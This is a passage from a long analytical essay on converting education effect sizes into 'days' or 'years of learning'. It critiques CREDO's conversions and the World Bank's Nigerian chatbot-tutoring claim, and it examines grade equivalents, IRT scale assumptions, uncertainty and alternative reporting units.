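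Estimating the annual gain from adults' scores creates problems that a school test would avoid. A 60-year-old's score reflects the schools of 50 years ago and everything that person has read or forgotten since. People who stayed in school longer may also have been better readers to begin with.

Another difficulty is that the size of an SD depends on who is tested. Adults who left school after anywhere from one to twelve years probably differ far more in reading than classmates of the same age do, so one SD among those adults would be a larger difference in skill than one SD among the classmates. If the adults' scores were twice as spread out, an effect of 0.20 SD among classmates would be 0.10 SD on the adults' scale, and the conversion would give twice the true number of years. Bloom and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which a national SD is usually larger than the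 SD of the students in a single study.

### The AI tutoring trial in Nigeria

That problem affects one of the best-known claims about AI in education. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, reported that six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot produced learning gains equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay wrote that students could make "years' worth of academic progress in just weeks".

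The trial took place in June and July 2024 at nine public secondary schools in Benin City. The students were about 15 and had volunteered for an after-school English programme. A lottery assigned some of them to twelve 90-minute sessions, where pairs shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, then powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept students on task. The other volunteers had only their normal lessons.

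Students who won a place scored 0.238 SD higher in English on the final test. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they scored 0.31 SD higher. These are large effects for an education programme. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median effect was 0.10 SD overall and 0.14 SD in reading. On the schools' regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material, the effect was 0.206 SD, so the students had learned more than how to answer the researchers' own questions.

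The trial had weaknesses. Only 759 of the 1,328 students in the lottery took the final test, 64% of those with a place and 50% of those without. De Simone and colleagues checked how much the missing scores could have distorted the result, and the effect remained positive and statistically significant. Leaving out the largest school cut the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.156 SD.

To get from SD to years, they followed Evans and Yuan's method but did not state the annual gain. Dividing 0.238 SD by 1.5 years, or 0.31 SD by two years, gives about 0.155 SD a year. Their cost figures point to the same rate. The programme cost about $48 per student and delivered 3.2 years of schooling per $100, or 1.54 years per student. That fits Evans and Yuan's pooled estimate of 6.5 years per SD almost exactly:

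0.238 SD × 6.5 years per SD = 1.55 years

0.31 SD × 6.5 years per SD = 2.02 years

The "business-as-usual" schooling in the claim is an average of how reading scores rise with schooling among adults in five countries: Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. Nigeria was not included. The separate estimates for those countries would put the effect on English anywhere from 1.0 years (Ghana's regression) to 3.1 years (Bolivia's simple averages). De Simone and colleagues chose Kenya as the country closest to Nigeria in income when they estimated future wages. Kenya's figures would make the effect on English 1.7 or 2.5 years.

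Converting the effect with American annual gains gives fewer years of learning, though sometimes only slightly fewer. Bloom and colleagues' reading gain for tenth grade, when students are about the same age as the Nigerian students, is 0.19 SD, which would make the effect 1.3 years. Lee and colleagues' figure of 0.40 SD would make it 0.6 years. A large part of the headline number comes from the slow measured growth of teenagers, which is not unique to Nigeria.

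The two-year figure is harder to defend than the 1.5-year figure. It comes from dividing a score that includes knowledge of AI and digital skills by a growth rate for reading. Adults' reading scores can't be used to estimate how much students normally learn about chatbots in a year. De Simone and colleagues use only the English result in the rest of their cost analysis, and readers have good reason to ignore the two-year figure.

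The English result is uncertain even before it is converted to years. Its margin of error runs from about 0.10 to 0.37 SD, or 0.7 to 2.4 years at the same rate. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the study's code for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. This is good evidence that the effects in SD are calculated correctly, but it doesn't show that the growth rate applies to Nigerian students.

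De Simone and colleagues also estimated the effect of a full school year of the programme, assuming every session helped as much as the first twelve. With perfect attendance, the estimate was 2.23 SD. At 6.5 years per SD, that is more than 14 years of schooling in one year, for students who are 15. Either the benefits would taper off or the conversion breaks down well before that point, and probably both are true.

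A different reference rate gives a much smaller estimate from the same data. Learning-adjusted years measure progress in years of high-quality schooling, which *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2023) defines as learning in a high-performing country such as Singapore. On this measure, De Simone and colleagues put the English gain at 0.3 years if it lasts one year, and at up to 0.9 if it lasts for the three years of school the students had left. Because the reference rate is the same everywhere, the same score gain does not count as more years where schools are weak.

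The researchers could have estimated a Nigerian rate with fairly little extra work by giving the same English test to students one year further on in the same nine schools. The difference between the two year groups would have been a rough annual gain, measured on the trial's own test and in the same SD units. Until someone does this, 0.238 SD in English after six weeks is the result to quote.

### One gain or several

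A researcher with a separate effect for each grade and subject should divide each effect by the annual gain for that grade and subject. In *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues (2012) make a similar argument about judging whether an effect is large. They compare using a general standard to judging a child's height against that of all vertebrate mammals.

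If a study needs a single overall figure, it is better to convert each grade's effect to days before averaging. Suppose a reading programme has an effect of 0.10 SD on equal numbers of first-graders and eighth-graders. Converting each effect first gives 12 and 69 days, an average of about 40. Averaging the two annual gains first gives 0.89 SD, and the effect becomes 20 days, because the first-graders' much larger gain dominates the denominator.

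Studies often report only one effect for many grades. A pooled annual gain is acceptable if the grades are close enough together that their separate gains would lead to much the same conclusion, and if the researcher names the grades included. Kuhfeld and colleagues suggest wording such as "averaging across grades 3–8" instead of a claim about "the average student". For mathematics in grades five to eight, an effect of 0.10 SD converts to 45 days using a pooled gain of 0.40 SD, and to between 32 and 60 days using the separate gains. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the decision being made.

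Where the grades are further apart, the researcher should give the results for the youngest and oldest students and leave out the average. CREDO published the charter schools' reading effect of 0.028 SD as 16 days. An effect of that size would be three days in first grade and 27 in tenth.

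## Adjusting for starting score and checking the scale

Even within one grade, subject and test, the same score gap can convert to different amounts of time, because students who start low often gain more than students who start high. Kuhfeld and colleagues illustrate this with two school districts where third-graders score 4 points lower in reading on NWEA's MAP Growth test than third-graders did before the pandemic. The typical student is at the 10th percentile nationally in one district and at the 90th in the other.

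| Starting point | Expected gain, autumn to spring | 4 points as a share of that gain | Counting 180 days | Counting 140 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 13.3 points | 30% | 54 days | 42 days |
| Average | 10.5 points | 38% | 69 days | 53 days |
| 90th percentile | 7.7 points | 52% | 94 days | 73 days |

If researchers used the average gain for both districts, they would report 38% of a school year for each. That is too much for the low-scoring district and too little for the high-scoring one.

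The last two columns differ because autumn to spring is less than a full school year. In MAP Growth guidance from Washington State's education department (OSPI, 2023), the usual autumn and spring tests are 28 weeks of instruction apart, and one spring test is 36 weeks from the next. Twenty-eight weeks contain at most 140 school days, so multiplying by 180 treats 28 weeks of growth as if it had taken 36, which adds more than a quarter to the result.

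### Predicting a gain from a starting score

Figures such as 13.3 and 7.7 are conditional norms, meaning the gain to expect from a student given the score that student started with. NWEA (2025), in its *2025 MAP Growth Norms Technical Manual*, describes how it calculates them. It gathered 116 million tests that 13.8 million students took between autumn 2022 and spring 2024, in about 30% of American public schools. For most grades in reading and mathematics, it then fitted a growth model to roughly 80,000 students. The model assumes that scores rise in a straight line during each school year and lets students differ in where they start and how fast they improve. NWEA uses the results in this formula:

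expected gain = average gain + b × (student's starting score − average starting score)

The slope, b, is the change in expected gain for each extra point of starting score. It equals the covariance between starting scores and gains, divided by the variance of starting scores. If third-graders' reading scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 16 points, the 10th percentile is 1.28 SD, or 20.5 points, below the average. The gains in the table then imply a slope of about −0.14, so a student who starts 10 points lower should gain about 1.4 points more.

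Luck explains part of this pattern. Some students with very low autumn scores were ill, distracted or unlucky in their guesses. Their luck will usually be closer to average in spring, so their scores will rise by more than they have learned. Students with very high autumn scores tend to have had good luck, so their gains look too small. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. NWEA's formula doesn't correct for it, because the gain is the spring score minus the observed autumn score, including any luck.

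Suppose that students' true starting level had no effect on how much they learned, but that luck shifted their scores with an SD of 3.2 points. Luck would then account for 4% of the variance in starting scores (3.2² ÷ 16²), which would produce a slope of −0.04. Students at the 10th percentile would seem to gain 0.8 points more than average. The gains in the table differ from the average by 2.8 points, so luck of this size would explain a bit under a third of the difference. With luck's effect removed, the 4-point gap would be 32% of a year in the low-scoring district and 47% in the high-scoring one. If luck had an SD of 4.8 points, the figures would be 35% and 42%.

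Whether to remove this luck depends on whether the gap is one student's or a whole district's. If a school picks a student because of a low score, that student's next score will probably rebound, and the norm is a sensible prediction. In a district average, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so we should expect little rebound. The 13.3 points in Kuhfeld and colleagues' example come from NWEA's 2020 norms for individual students. If NWEA calculated those norms as it did the 2025 ones, 13.3 points is probably too high for a whole district.

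NWEA also publishes norms for schools, based on each school's average in each grade. These can support the opposite adjustment. In fourth-grade mathematics, the SD of school averages grows from 6.94 points in autumn to 9.43 in spring. Unless the schools' ranking changed a great deal during the year, those that started high must have gained more than those that started low. A low-scoring school's gap would then equal more days of learning than the average gain suggests.

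### Grade-equivalent scores

Test publishers were converting scores into time long before anyone used the term "days of learning." A grade-equivalent score matches a student's result to the grade and month in which it would be typical. Betebenner and DePascale write that these scores usually run from 0.0, the start of kindergarten, to 12.9, the end of twelfth grade, with ten months in each school year. A student who matches the median sixth-grader at the start of the year gets 6.0, and one who matches the median at the end gets 6.9.

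A sixth-grader who gets 8.3 on the sixth-grade reading test has done as well *on that test* as a typical eighth-grader would in the third month of the year. Because the test is designed for sixth grade, a high score shows that the child is very good at sixth-grade reading. Parents may wrongly conclude that the child is ready for eighth-grade work.

Low scores are harder to interpret. A sixth-grader with a grade equivalent of 4.9 has, in principle, matched what a student at the end of fourth grade would score on the sixth-grade test, but few fourth-graders take that test. Grade equivalents below 6.0 are also very common among sixth-graders tested at the start of the year, because half of them score below the median, however well their schools are doing.

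Most of these comparisons use estimated scores. Publishers do not usually give the sixth-grade test to a sample of eighth-graders in the third month of the year, so they estimate what those students would have scored by interpolating between the results they have and extrapolating beyond them.

Extrapolation is riskier because no later result limits the error. Suppose a publisher has results up to eighth grade, finds that the median rises 8 points a year, and assumes this continues. It will place a student who scores 24 points above the eighth-grade median three years higher, in eleventh grade. If high-school students gain only 4 points a year, the same score belongs six years higher, beyond twelfth grade.

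Specialists rejected grade equivalents decades ago, and Camilli notes that the field has moved away from them. Betebenner and DePascale argue that the newer conversions rest on the same principle. Researchers still take the gain observed between two neighbouring grades and apply it to gaps of any size, even when they have no data on how long students take to close those gaps.

Betebenner and DePascale see an advantage in the older form, the grade equivalent. A grade equivalent of 5.7 refers to the seventh month of fifth grade, and teachers know that students learn more in some months than in others. "Seven months of learning" doesn't refer to particular months of the school year, so readers are more likely to assume that students learn the same amount every month.

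### When a third of students learn two years' worth in one

Betebenner and DePascale used four states' test results to check whether years of learning make sense for individual students. In one set of mathematics scores, students gained an average of 0.41 SD between third and fourth grade. Among the lowest-scoring tenth of third-graders, 74.4% gained more than that, compared with 15.7% of the highest-scoring tenth. At least some of this difference must be regression to the mean.

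They then asked how unusual it would be to make two years' progress in one. They took each student's actual gain over two years, for example from third to fifth grade, and calculated what percentage of students with the same starting score gained less than that in one year. In the state whose results they describe in detail, which had about 65,000 students in each grade, that percentage was in the mid to upper 60s for third-graders.

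Roughly a third of third-graders gained "two years" or more in one year. Half gained less than a year's worth, because a year is defined as the typical gain, and 17% gained between one and two years' worth. About a quarter of the highest-scoring students had the same score or a lower one. Gains of two years or more and gains of zero or less were both more common in later grades.

Betebenner and DePascale find these results unbelievable and conclude that the tests cannot support any claims about months or weeks of learning. I think they are right about the results, but their conclusion goes further than the evidence.

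Test error alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that every student truly gained 0.41 SD and that luck accounted for 10% of the variance in each year's scores. The luck in the two scores would give measured gains an SD of 0.45. About 18% of students would then appear to gain two years' worth or more, and another 18% would appear to learn nothing.

A year of learning is a poor unit for one child's result because a year's growth is small compared with the error in measuring it. Averaging over thousands of students removes most of that error. For individuals, Betebenner and DePascale suggest reporting only whether growth was substantially below, near or substantially above a year's worth.

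### Linking tests from different grades

Test makers usually build vertical scales, which comparisons between grades require, with item response theory (IRT). IRT is a family of models that estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

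probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% for a student one unit higher and 88% for a student two units higher.

Test makers link neighbouring grades through the questions that both grades answer. Suppose they first analyse each grade separately, setting the average student's ability to zero each time. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.3 for fourth-graders and −0.1 for fifth-graders. The questions are identical, so the fifth-graders must be 0.4 units more able on average. Adding 0.4 to every fifth-grade score puts both grades on one scale, and repeating the process adds later grades.

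An error in one link affects any comparison that spans it. Third-graders and eighth-graders may have no questions in common, so the distance between their scores depends on every link in between.

NAEP, the source of CREDO's factor, has no such link between grades. In *A Closer Look at NAEP*, the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the test, lists as a common misconception the belief that a change in points corresponds to a grade level of knowledge. The board gives two reasons for rejecting such comparisons. Each subject and grade has its own scale, so results cannot be compared across grades, and what counts as grade level depends on local curricula and tests, which NAEP does not follow. A better scale could make results comparable across grades, but the meaning of grade level would still depend on local curricula and tests.

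### A rescaling that reverses the result

Even a well-linked scale may not have equal intervals. On an interval scale, equal differences in score stand for equal amounts of what the test measures, so going from 20 to 30 is as much progress as going from 60 to 70. If a scale only ranks students correctly, any other scale that keeps them in the same order fits the ranking equally well.

This example uses three invented groups. For simplicity, all the students in a group have the same score. The reference group's gain defines a school year. The second scale squares each score and divides by 100, which keeps the students in the same order.

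| Group | Original scores | Gain | Days of learning | Rescaled scores | Gain | Days of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 to 50 | 10 | 180 | 16 to 25 | 9 | 180 |
| A | 20 to 30 | 10 | 180 | 4 to 9 | 5 | 100 |
| B | 60 to 68 | 8 | 144 | 36 to 46.2 | 10.2 | 205 |

Group A gained more than group B on the original scale, but group B gained twice as much as group A on the rescaled one. Dividing by the SD would not resolve this disagreement, because it changes all gains on a scale by the same factor. The ranking of students would not resolve it either, because it is identical on both scales. Choosing between the scales requires knowing whether the material between 20 and 30 amounts to more learning than the material between 60 and 68.

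Some conclusions hold under any such rescaling. If two groups of identical students start at 40 and one finishes at 50 and the other at 54, the second group gained more on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Real groups contain a mixture of scores, so rescaling can reverse even a comparison of their averages at a single time. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, a note on measurement theory, gives an example in which ratings from 1 to 5 become 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200. The group that had the lower average then has the higher one, 101 to 100, although the order of the medians stays the same.

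### Rescaling real test scores

In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) looked for order-preserving scales that would change the well-known finding that the reading gap between Black and white American children widens in the first years of school. They used data from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, which followed a national sample of children who started kindergarten in 1998, and from the Peabody Individual Achievement Test, which a separate survey gave to children every two years.

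For each test, they searched for the scale on which the gap grew least and the scale on which it grew most. They also looked for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. The table gives the gap in standard deviations.

| Scale | Longitudinal study, kindergarten | Longitudinal study, grade 3 | Peabody test, kindergarten | Peabody test, grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
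| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Best prediction | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The gap more than doubles on the published Peabody scale but shrinks slightly on the scale that best predicts later scores. In the longitudinal study, the gap still widens on the best-predicting scale, but only after first grade.

The scales with the least and most growth are worst cases. On the Peabody test, they treat nearly all children within a broad band as equal, then jump sharply at the next band. Bond and Lang concede that these scales are probably implausible, though they resemble the proficiency levels that many schools use. The best-predicting scale is a fairer test, but on the Peabody it raises the correlation with an earlier vocabulary test only from 0.32 to 0.35. About 18% of third-graders scored higher than any kindergartener, so the kindergarten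 data could not show how to space the top scores.

Bond and Lang later tried to give the scale a meaning outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, they replaced each score with the average amount of education that students with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for test error, the Black-White gap was large but roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. Years of education are a real unit of time, but they measure how long students eventually stay in school, not how long it took them to learn something.

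The size of the scale error needed to overturn a result depends on the kind of result. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, a preliminary Federal Reserve working paper, calculated the smallest error that could reverse a gap's direction. For the reading gap between Black and white students in one survey, the published and true scales would have to differ by at least 2 SD somewhere. A difference of 0.15 SD could be enough to reverse the change over time in the reading gap between richer and poorer students. These are also worst cases, but only the 0.15 SD error is plausible.

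Routine choices about how to scale scores also affect results. *Sensitivity of School-Performance Ratings to Scaling Decisions* compares two ways of turning test answers into scores for 1,243 schools. Switching between them moved schools by an average of 50 to 132 places in the rankings, depending on the analysis. The effect was larger when many students scored near the top of the test, mainly because the two methods assigned different values to the highest possible score. This is another reason to be particularly cautious about gains among high scorers, whose small expected gains already inflate the number of days.

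### What item response models assume

Test makers have a serious argument that their scales do measure in equal intervals. NWEA, in *Normative Data & RIT Scores*, compares its scale to a ruler marked in centimetres and states that the intervals are equal at every grade and level of performance. The argument comes from IRT. In the Rasch model, one extra unit of ability multiplies any student's odds of answering any question correctly by about 2.7. A unit therefore means the same for a weak student facing an easy question as for a strong student facing a hard one. Squaring the scores would destroy this property.

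*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) lists the conditions the argument needs. If one student is more likely than another to answer some question correctly, the same must be true for every question. If one question is harder than another for some student, it must be harder for every student. Further conditions require a regular trade-off between ability and difficulty, so that in the simplest case a slightly better student is as likely to answer a slightly harder question correctly as a weaker student is to answer an easier one. When all these conditions hold, ability and difficulty fit an additive scale, and the only choices left are where to put zero and how large to make the unit.

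School tests can easily break the first two conditions. If one class has studied fractions and another has studied geometry, each will find the other's questions harder, and no single ordering of difficulty fits both. Ballou quotes the psychometrician Wendy Yen on a similar problem with young readers, who learn the names of letters, then their sounds, then the meaning of groups of letters. It isn't clear how many units of a single ability should separate these skills. The conditions apply to each student's true chance of answering each question correctly, but researchers see only one right or wrong answer.

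A good fit between the Rasch model and the data also does not show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability. The model can be rewritten so that a student's odds of answering a question correctly equal ability divided by difficulty. Students with abilities of 1, 2 and 4 on this new scale are at 0, 0.69 and 1.39 on the usual one. The step from the first student to the second is as large as the step from the second to the third on the usual scale, but half as large on the new one. Both versions predict the same answers, so no test result could favour either.

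According to Ballou, the psychometrician Frederic Lord replaced the usual ability scale with a curved one in 1975, adjusted the model to match, and found no firm basis for preferring the original. The proof of equal intervals holds only if one chooses to combine ability and difficulty by subtraction. That choice may be convenient, but it does not show that equal steps take equal amounts of learning. The same ambiguity affects IRT-based capability indices for AI models.

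Bond and Lang's results are weaker evidence against IRT than they may seem. The longitudinal study used IRT to score its tests, but the published scores estimate how many questions a child would have answered correctly on the full test. Ballou explains that such scores depend on which questions the test contains, even if the underlying ability scale does not. So a defender of IRT could accept that the published scores lack equal intervals but maintain that the ability estimates have them.

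Betebenner and DePascale also object that time has a true zero and test scores do not. This is less of a problem, because days of learning come from dividing one score difference by another. If the test scores form an interval scale, that ratio is the same wherever zero is, so the division is valid.

### Keeping to the same part of the scale

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing reference students whose scores cover the same part of the scale as the gap. In the invented example, groups A and B started far from the reference group, and rescaling changed their results by 80 and 61 days. Now suppose a tutored group starts at 40, like the reference group, and finishes at 54 instead of 50. The extra 4 points equal 72 days on the original scale. On the squared scale, the gap is 4.2 points and the reference group's gain is 9, which gives 83 days. The result changes by only 11 days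 because squaring stretches the gap and the reference gain by similar amounts.

This is another reason to use gains from students with similar starting scores. Doing so allows for different rates of growth and also makes the answer less sensitive to the spacing of the scale.

Researchers would not need a scale with equal intervals if they could test often enough. They could keep testing the reference students until their median score rose from 50 to 54, then count the school days that had passed. That count would be the same on any rescaling that kept the scores in the same order. Studies rarely test students this often, so researchers have to estimate when the median reached 54 from tests months apart, and that estimate depends on how the scale spaces the scores. The closer together the tests are, the less the spacing can affect the estimate.

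## Checking and reporting the converted figure

Even with a suitable annual gain and a sound scale, the converted figure is one estimate divided by another. An effect of 0.10 SD and an annual gain of 0.31 SD give 58 days of learning, which looks more exact than either estimate. Before publishing the figure, a researcher should work out its margin of error, recalculate it with other annual gains, and check whether the result is plausible.

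### Carrying over the uncertainty

A standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically be from the truth if researchers repeated the study with different students. Suppose the effect of 0.10 SD has a standard error of 0.03 and the gain of 0.31 SD has one of 0.05. These are 30% and 16% of the estimates themselves. If the two errors are independent, the percentages combine like this:

standard error of the result ≈ 58 days × √((0.03 ÷ 0.10)² + (0.05 ÷ 0.31)²) = 58 × 0.34 = 20 days

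The 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 97 days, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Treating the annual gain as exact would narrow the interval to 24 to 92 days, so most of the uncertainty here comes from the effect estimate.

Many trials are less precise than this one. In large trials commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation and a similar American agency, the median 95% interval is 0.24 SD wide, according to Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis in *Should We Communicate the Uncertainty of Educational Effects to Teachers?* If a trial with an interval that wide found an effect of 0.10 SD, the true effect could plausibly be from −0.02 to 0.22 SD, or −12 to 128 days, before adding any uncertainty in the annual gain.

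The formula understates the error when the annual gain comes from the study's own comparison group. If those students happen to do badly on the final test, the effect looks too large and the annual gain too small, and both mistakes increase the number of days. A researcher with the full data can account for this by repeatedly resampling the students and redoing the whole calculation for each sample.

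The symmetrical interval is also only an approximation. Fieller's method gives a more exact interval, which includes every number of years for which the gain over that time differs from the effect by no more than chance could explain. In this example, it runs from 23 to 106 days. The upper end is further from 58 because decreasing the annual gain raises the result more than increasing it by the same amount lowers the result.

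When the annual gain is close to zero, the interval for the converted figure can have no upper limit. Bloom and colleagues estimate the reading gain from tenth to eleventh grade at 0.19 SD, with a margin of error of 0.17 SD, so the true gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36 SD. Even if the effect were exactly 0.10 SD, it could equal anywhere from 50 to 900 days of learning.

From eleventh to twelfth grade, the annual gain is 0.06 SD with a margin of error of 0.11 SD, so the range includes zero. The closer the true gain is to zero, the more time an effect of 0.10 SD converts to, without limit. If scores fall over the year, the converted figure is negative. The interval therefore consists of everything above 106 days and everything below −360 days. The symmetrical formula doesn't show this problem because it always produces a finite margin of error. As a rule, a researcher should not convert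 an effect to time if the annual gain is less than about two standard errors from zero.

### Trying other annual gains

The choice of annual gain can matter more than the margin of error. In 2019 Matthew Baird and John Pane of RAND tested this with results from 100 American schools that had adopted personalised learning, which adapts teaching to each student. Most of the schools were in low-income urban areas. About 22,000 of their students and 370,000 matched students elsewhere took NWEA's MAP test in autumn 2014 and spring 2015. The average effect was 0.13 SD in both reading and mathematics.

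Baird and Pane converted the effects using six different annual gains. The crudest was a flat 0.25 SD for every grade and subject, the rate on which CREDO based its old conversion factor. They also used Bloom and colleagues' gains for each grade, NWEA's national norms, and NWEA's norms for students with the same starting scores. They calculated the other two from the comparison students' own progress, with and without adjusting for those students' characteristics.

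For reading in grades one to ten combined, the results ranged from 0.23 to 1.13 years, or 41 to 203 days. The most stable result was for sixth-grade reading, where an effect of 0.10 SD converted to between five and 15 weeks. The 15 weeks probably came from the flat rate of 0.25 SD a year, at which 0.10 SD is 0.4 of a school year. Bloom and colleagues' gain for that grade would give 11 weeks. The five weeks must come from an annual gain of around 0.7 SD, about twice Bloom and colleagues' figure, so the lowest estimate needs as much explanation as the highest.

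The least stable conversion was for eleventh-grade reading, where personalised learning had an effect of −0.20 SD. One method converted this to −276 years of learning, with a margin of error of more than 5,000 years, and another converted it to +37 years. Dividing the effect by each result shows that the first method must have used an annual gain of about 0.0007 SD and the second a gain of about −0.005 SD. These gains differ by less than 0.01 SD, but the results are more than 300 years apart because both gains are close to zero and have opposite signs.

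The positive result is as bad for the programme as the negative one. RAND explains that it means students lost as much in one year as the comparison students would have lost in 37. On the percentile scale, the same effect is a poor but ordinary result, moving a typical student down about eight points.

The choice of gain can also change a spending decision. The NewSchools Venture Fund, which invests in education, converted the results of an earlier RAND study of personalised learning into 122 extra days of learning a year. It projected that a $4 billion investment in innovative schools would bring benefits worth $8 billion to $20 billion. RAND got 25 days using methods with fewer assumptions, which cut the benefits to between $1.6 billion and $4 billion, so the investment would at best break even.

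Kuhfeld and colleagues recommend repeating the conversion with every plausible annual gain and reporting the range of results. If that range is very wide, such as one month to two years, they suggest leaving the conversion out. The range should be based only on annual gains a researcher could defend for the students in question. A flat 0.25 SD is not defensible for first-graders, and including it would make the result look more uncertain than it is. Baird and Pane prefer using the comparison group's gain where the study measured it, because this requires the fewest assumptions.

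### Asking whether the result could be true

CREDO's 2015 result for online charter schools shows why a plausibility check is necessary. Education Next's *Online Charters Mostly Don’t Work* reports that their students gained 0.25 SD less in mathematics than matched students, which CREDO converted to 180 fewer days of learning. The press read this as a year without school. CREDO's director, Macke Raymond, encouraged that reading on a press call by comparing the students' progress in mathematics to missing a whole year of school (Herold, 2015, *Cyber Charters Have ‘Overwhelming Negative Impact,’ CREDO Study Finds*).

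A reader can check such a claim by subtracting the size of the effect from the comparison students' annual gain, which gives the online students' gain. If the comparison students gained 0.25 SD, the online students gained nothing. But Bloom and colleagues report mathematics gains averaging 0.40 SD a year between fourth and eighth grade. At that rate, the online students would have gained 0.15 SD, more than a third of a normal year. RAND's recalculated loss of 128 days implies an annual gain of about 0.35 SD, so the online students would have gained 0.10 SD. The claim that they learned nothing in a year therefore depends on CREDO's assumption that students normally gain exactly 0.25 SD.

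Some of the annual gain comes from outside school, so a child who missed the whole year might still make some progress. Gaining nothing is therefore not the same as missing school, either. CREDO compared types of school, but Baird and Pane point out that a study has to vary the amount of schooling to find out how extra or missing days affect scores.

The Florida result of −325 days fails the check even with CREDO's newer factor, which changes it to −261 days. That figure would still mean students ended the year knowing less than when they started. Before publishing a figure below −180 days for a single year, a researcher should check whether the students' own scores fell. If the scores rose, the annual gain used in the conversion is too small for these students.

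The underlying finding can be right even when the converted figure in days is implausible. An effect of −0.25 SD would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 40th, and Herold reports that 88% of the online schools had weaker growth in mathematics than their comparison schools. CREDO's later study again found a large loss. *A Closer Look* (Woodworth, Raymond and Lee, 2024) describes students as making only a third of a year's progress in mathematics, which is bad but believable. It gives the loss as 128 days in the text and 124 in the chart. The 128 matches RAND's figure only by coincidence, since RAND was recalculating the 2015 result.

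Woodworth and colleagues also report that more than a third of online students gained more than their matched peers, so even a believable average can be far from a particular child's gain.

### Other units for the same effect

Baird and Pane compared years of learning with three alternatives: percentiles, the chance of passing a threshold, and comparisons with known gaps or effects. The table applies each to an effect of 0.13 SD.

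| Unit | An effect of 0.13 SD | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Days of learning | 75 days at an annual gain of 0.31 SD | The annual gain |
| Percentile | From the 50th to the 55th | The student's starting position |
| Passing a threshold | 3 more proficient students in every 100 | Where the pass mark is |
| Comparison with a gap | 22% of the Black-white reading gap | The size of the gap |
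| Comparison with another programme | 59% of the effect of cutting early-grade classes from 22 students to 15 | The programme chosen |

The percentile comes from the bell curve, on which a student 0.13 SD above the average scores higher than 55.2% of students. RAND gives the 56th percentile for the same effect, perhaps because of how Baird and Pane averaged the results across grades. The same effect raises the percentile less for students who start further from the average, so a student at the 90th percentile would reach only the 92nd.

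For the threshold, Baird and Pane estimated from the data that the programme raised the chance of being rated proficient in mathematics by three percentage points, from 27% to 30%. That is an 11% increase in the number of proficient students. Shifting a bell curve by 0.13 SD would have added 4.5 points, so the programme may have helped students near the pass mark less than it helped the average student. The same shift would have added about five points if half the students had already been proficient, and about two if 90% had been. A threshold figure should therefore always come with the starting percentage.

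Like days of learning, comparisons with other effects become unreliable when the divisor is small. The urban-rural gap in reading was only 0.07 SD, so the programme's effect of 0.13 SD was 1.83 times the gap, with a standard error of 3.16. A wider set of results can be a better guide. In the large trials that Lortie-Forgues and colleagues describe, 80% of effects fell between −0.06 and 0.20 SD, so 0.13 SD is towards the upper end.

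Baird and Pane judged the four units by six criteria. A good unit should be easy to interpret, rest on clear and valid assumptions, and add little statistical uncertainty. It should also stay within plausible limits, give similar answers however researchers calculate it, and use all the relevant data. Percentiles ranked first. Years of learning ranked last, and ease of interpretation was that unit's only strength. They recommended never using time units.

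Baird and Pane have a strong statistical case. Percentiles can't produce a result like 276 years, because nobody can move more than 50 points from the middle. Researchers can also directly count how many comparison students a treated student would overtake, and that count doesn't change if the scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. But Baird and Pane did not test how well readers understood the four units.

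### What teachers take from the figures

In *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021) ran that test with two groups of 250 teachers in England. Both groups read five descriptions of the same effect, a gain of 0.15 SD on the national mathematics test for 10- and 11-year-olds. The first group saw all five together and rated how informative each was, from 1 to 7. The second group saw them on separate pages, as if they came from five different programmes, and rated how effective each programme was without being told that the effects were identical.

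| Unit | What the teachers read | Informative | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of progress | 2 additional months | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Passing a threshold | 83.2% passed, compared with 79% | 5.19 | 4.43 |
| Share above the comparison average | 56% scored above it | 3.32 | 4.19 |
| Percentile | From the 50th to the 56th | 3.33 | 4.10 |
| Test score | 106.1, compared with 105.0, out of 120 | 4.74 | 3.24 |

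Percentiles, Baird and Pane's first choice, were among the least informative to teachers. Months were much more informative, but they also made the programme look most effective. When the effect was given in months, 71% of teachers rated it above the middle of the scale, compared with 20% when it was given in test points. The pattern was much the same in only the first description each teacher saw, so it did not come from teachers comparing descriptions.

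The two-month figure came from the Education Endowment Foundation's conversion table, which is cautious. CREDO's factor would have given 87 days, or nearly half a school year. Lortie-Forgues and colleagues expect a larger number of months would have made the programme look even more effective.

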